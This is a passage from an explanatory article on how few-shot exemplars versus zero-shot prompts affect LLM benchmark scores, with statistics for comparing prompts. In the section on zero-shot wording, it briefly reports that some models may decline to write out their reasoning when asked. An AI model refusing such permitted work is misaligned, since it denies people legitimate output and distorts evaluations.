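The cost of longer prompts matters less. The *GPQA Diamond* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an open-source testing toolkit, gives an average prompt length of 841 characters, or about 210 tokens. Five questions of that length, with short solutions like those Vals AI used, come to about 1,700 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 used around 10,500 tokens per question with thinking on. The same examples also precede every question, so the provider can store its processing of them and charge less to reuse it. Length becomes a problem when the examples contain full reasoning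 traces, which can take up room that the model needs for its own reasoning.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut total tokens by 41% to 66% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. But its advice on leaner prompts covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from cutting examples. Coding agents also work over many steps, and the same prompt text can affect every step.

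The best reason to use zero-shot prompting is that it rules out exemplar bias. Without examples in the prompt, a model can't copy a run of A answers, a short solution style or an irrelevant method from them. The evaluator still has to shuffle the options, because the model can prefer certain letters anyway. For example, llama-30B avoided C without any exemplars.

Zero-shot prompting sacrifices little accuracy. Examples gave strong instruction-tuned models no detectable gain on GSM8K. They raised the Claude 3 models' scores by about three points on GPQA Diamond but by almost nothing on the rest of the GPQA Main set.

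### What the developers advise

The companies that make the models favor examples more than the evaluators do. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, tells users to try a prompt without examples first and add a few if the output has complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions closely, because a mismatch can produce poor results. The guide also says that telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes make them do worse.

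OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, presents examples as a way to steer a model towards a new task. Its sample prompt classifies product reviews and includes one positive, one neutral and one negative example, so no label is more common than another. *Using GPT-5.6* suggests keeping examples only when they "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap". *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to OpenAI's newest models, has no advice on few-shot examples.

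Anthropic recommends examples more strongly. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that a few well-made examples improve accuracy and consistency. It also warns about exemplar bias, saying that examples should "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns". Worked examples also influence how the model thinks through similar problems, so Anthropic suggests giving the problem, the method and the expected answer. It doesn't recommend spelling out the reasoning in an instruction, because a general request such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a hand-written plan. An older Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking tips*, similarly suggested that users might get better results by letting the model think in its own way.

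Google's *Prompt design strategies* goes furthest in recommending few-shot examples, advising that prompts always include them, though it warns that too many can make a model fit its response to them too closely. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* starts with general instructions instead, but adds that several examples can improve the accuracy of thinking models. The guide's sample prompt gives two one-line answers about geography and then asks for the longest river in the world. The examples got the model to answer in two words, "Amazon River", but most reference works list the Nile.

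*Prompt design strategies* also shows how easily examples change a model's choice. The prompt asks which of two explanations of how snow forms is better, a long one or a short one. Without examples, the model picked the long one. Google then added two solved questions in which the shorter explanation was correct, and the model switched to the short one. The correct answer came second in one example and first in the other, so the model must have picked up something other than a favored position, most likely length.

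Developers want this effect in an application, but on a benchmark it would be exemplar bias. The three companies write these guides for people building products, who care about format and tone, and they support the advice on examples with illustrations, not benchmark scores. So the guides don't really conflict with the evaluators' practice, and they aren't evidence that examples raise scores on GPQA.

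### How evaluators run GPQA now

Evaluators mostly agree on the main prompting choices. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI uses zero-shot CoT prompts, an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) and each model's default temperature. It doesn't test base models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls for clear instructions "without examples or demonstrations" and a search pattern to extract the answer. The firm dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index on September 4, 2026, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

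Open testing tools follow the same approach. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* prompts for a chain of thought by default and runs each question four times. EvalScope uses no exemplars by default but offers a 5-shot version, and it shuffles the answer options. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* runs each question five times and scores all 990 responses. It also gives the dataset version, option shuffle and prompt template, which is more than most evaluators publish.

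Four or five runs are enough for a rough score but not for comparing prompts with similar scores. If the spread between runs is 1.48 points, as in the Olmo 3 tests, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard deviation of about one point. A true two-point gain from exemplars would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### A zero-shot prompt also affects the score

An evaluator who leaves out the exemplars still has to write the instruction, and its wording can matter. The Tülu 3 prompt includes an instruction to reason concisely, which suited an instruction-tuned model in 2024 but could lead a reasoning model to stop too early. Anthropic also notes that some of its current models might decline when prompted to write out their reasoning. A scoring program would count each refusal as a wrong answer, so a chain-of-thought prompt that raised scores in 2022 might lower them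 now. No known test measures how often this happens on GPQA.

The rule for extracting answers can lower a score more than the prompt's wording does. Lambert cites a survey in which formatting mismatches cut a model's score from 60% to near zero, and says it is much easier to lose accuracy through a prompt than to gain it. Training data is one cause of these mismatches. One popular collection of math solutions puts each answer in a box, while another ends each solution with "The answer is:". A model trained on one may not follow the other's format unless the prompt asks for it.

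Evaluators also need to remove a reasoning model's marked thinking sections before looking for the answer, as Liquid AI does. Otherwise, even an ordinary zero-shot prompt can produce a wrong score. For example, if a model writes "the answer is (B)" in its thinking, finds a sign error, and finally answers (D), a rule that takes the first match would score (B).

Details like these make a published zero-shot score hard to reproduce. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that two Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's published 82.8% and 86.4%, both in Artificial Analysis's tests and in the user's own runs with simple-evals. This is only one user's check, and the gap could come from the prompt, tools or a vote over several answers. But it is as large as the gain that few-shot examples gave Claude 3 on the same test.

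### When examples are still worth using

Base models most clearly need examples, and zero-shot prompts don't suit all of them even on the hard problems for which Yandex chose to leave examples out. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could solve difficult problems without examples, though only in a few attempts, while GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse. A zero-shot comparison of all these models would mostly have measured how readily each one starts a solution without examples.

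Few-shot examples can also help small or old instruction-tuned models, as they did for LLaMA3.2-1B on GSM8K. They are useful for tasks that only the examples define, such as puzzles with a hidden rule.

Examples can also show a model an unusual output format, but this is becoming a weaker reason to use them. Anthropic now suggests that developers first ask for the format they want, because its newer models can reliably match complex ones. Some providers can also force the output into a given structure. If an evaluator uses an example only to show the format, a trivial one, like the small integral in Vals AI's MATH prompt, gives the model less to copy than five full solutions.

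In the remaining case, the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do. They should try exemplars along with other prompts, because one bad prompt can hide an ability. Yandex did something similar when it chose exemplars that gave consistently strong results across several models.

This kind of search inflates scores if the evaluator uses the test itself to choose the best prompt. Suppose eight prompts are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.48 points. The highest of the eight scores will, on average, be about 2.1 points too high. The evaluator can avoid the problem by using other questions to choose the prompt and then running it once on the test.

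### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra with a table listing its MMLU score as 90.0% and GPT-4's as 86.4%. GPT-4's was an ordinary 5-shot score, but Gemini's came from a method Google labeled CoT@32, in which the model writes 32 chains of thought for each question. The majority answer counts if enough of them agree, and otherwise the method uses the answer the model gives without a chain of thought.

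Google's technical report on Gemini gave the scores of both models under both methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| CoT@32 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 2.7 |

GPT-4 led Gemini by 2.7 points on MMLU when both used the same 5-shot prompt, but Gemini led by the same margin when both used CoT@32. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 2.7 points is almost 400 questions, too many to be noise. The announced 3.6-point lead compared Gemini's CoT@32 score with GPT-4's 5-shot score, so it mixed a difference between the models with a difference between the methods. CoT@32 added 6.3 points to Gemini's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's.

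The two methods differed in reasoning and voting as well as exemplars, but changing the exemplars alone can also reverse a ranking. In GSM8K tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral led Llama-3.1-8B by 16.5 points with only the question in the prompt, but Llama led by 6.8 points with eight training-set exemplars added. No fixed correction would therefore convert 8-shot scores to zero-shot scores for both models.

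Benchmark tables still mix prompting methods. OpenAI's simple-evals lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5-shot MMLU score of 83.7 beside zero-shot scores for OpenAI's own models, and marks Gemini's prompt as "unknown". Its Claude 3 Opus row combines a zero-shot GPQA score with a 5-shot MMLU score. Labels can also be wrong. Somani lists GPT-4's MMLU score as zero-shot, but OpenAI's report on the model lists it as 5-shot.

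### Checking a set of examples

An evaluator who wants exemplars should first run the benchmark without them to get a baseline and test the answer-extraction rule. The evaluator can test the rule on a few dozen invented responses with known answers, such as one that revises its answer halfway, one that adds a calculation after the boxed answer and one that never finishes. The evaluator should then read the real responses in which the rule found no answer, and report their number separately. In *D-COT*, they made up nearly a third of the responses to the standard prompt.

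The next step is to draw several sets of exemplars that share no questions, because the choice of exemplars is a source of error that running one set many times doesn't reduce. For GSM8K, the exemplars can come from the training questions. For GPQA Diamond, they can come from the 250 Main set questions that aren't in Diamond, but an expert should check each solution, since one of the five in Vals AI's prompt had a wrong number.

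Let τ be the standard deviation between exemplar sets, σ the standard deviation between runs, *m* the number of sets and *k* the number of runs for each set. The average few-shot score then has a standard error of

√(τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mk*)).

Suppose τ = 2 points (an invented value) and σ = 1.48 points. Ten runs of a single example set give a standard error of about 2.1 points, while two runs of each of five sets give about 1.0 points with the same number of responses.

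For a four-option test, four exemplars are easier to balance than five, because each letter can be correct once. The evaluator can then make four versions of each set by shifting every correct answer one letter along each time, so that A, B, C, D becomes B, C, D, A. Across the four versions, each exemplar's correct answer appears at every letter. Balancing the last exemplar matters because models can favor the most recent answer.

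Balancing the exemplars' answers prevents the bias, but to measure it, the evaluator can run one more version in which every exemplar's answer is A, and count how often the model chooses A on questions where A is wrong. In a hypothetical test, 150 questions have a correct answer other than A. The model picks A on 12 of them after balanced exemplars and on 27 after all-A exemplars. The all-A exemplars have raised the rate of wrong A answers by 10 percentage points, even if the overall score has hardly changed. If the effect is that large, the evaluator can drop the exemplars, or replace the letters with dashes and ask for the full text of the answer, as Nowak and colleagues did.

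Evaluators now can't avoid repeat runs for some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting and the options that return token probabilities, because the models don't support them. Evaluators therefore can't set the temperature to zero, score by log-likelihood, or use Zhao and colleagues' calibration method.

### Comparing two prompts question by question

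Total scores don't show how often two prompts disagree. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. The following example uses invented numbers for one run of each prompt on GPQA Diamond.

| | Right with four exemplars | Wrong with four exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with no exemplars | 118 | 12 |
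| Wrong with no exemplars | 21 | 47 |

The zero-shot prompt got 130 questions right (65.7%) and the few-shot prompt got 139 (70.2%), so the exemplars seem to have added 4.5 points. Both prompts got the same 118 questions right and the same 47 wrong, so only the other 33, which just one prompt got right, help show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, those 33 would be split close to evenly between them.

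With *b* questions that only the zero-shot prompt got right and *c* that only the few-shot prompt got right, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (12 − 21)² / 33 ≈ 2.45.

This result isn't significant at the 5% level, which usually requires a statistic above 3.84. With counts this small, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. Thirty-three fair coin tosses split 21 to 12 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 16% of the time, so the evaluator can't rule out luck. With 33 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 23 to 10, a gain of 6.6 points, to pass the 5% threshold.

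The same gain can be much stronger evidence when the two prompts' results rarely differ. Suppose the model answered 2 questions correctly only with the zero-shot prompt and 11 only with the few-shot prompt. The totals could still be 130 and 139, but 13 coin tosses would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

The 134-to-62 split that Wang and colleagues found between valid and invalid exemplars on GSM8K gives a statistic of 26.4, far above the threshold. The 92-to-91 split for LLaMA3.1-8B with and without exemplars gives a statistic of almost zero.

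McNemar's test needs one right or wrong result for each question under each prompt. With several runs, the evaluator can instead find the share of runs in which the model got each question right under each prompt, subtract the zero-shot share from the few-shot share, and average these differences over the questions. For 198 questions, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √198. This method uses all the runs and still compares the two prompts question by question.

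The test also applies only to the exemplar set that the evaluator ran. If the evaluator tests five sets separately and none of them has any effect, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold could still be as high as about 23%. It is better to average over the sets for the main comparison and use the individual results to measure spread.

A useful report gives the zero-shot score and the average few-shot score with their standard errors, the lowest and highest scores among the example sets, the number of responses without an answer, and the full text of every prompt. Ten zero-shot runs and two runs of each of five example sets produce 3,960 responses on GPQA Diamond. At Claude Opus 4.5's 10,500 tokens per question, they would use about 42 million tokens, not counting the extra runs for rotating the answer letters.
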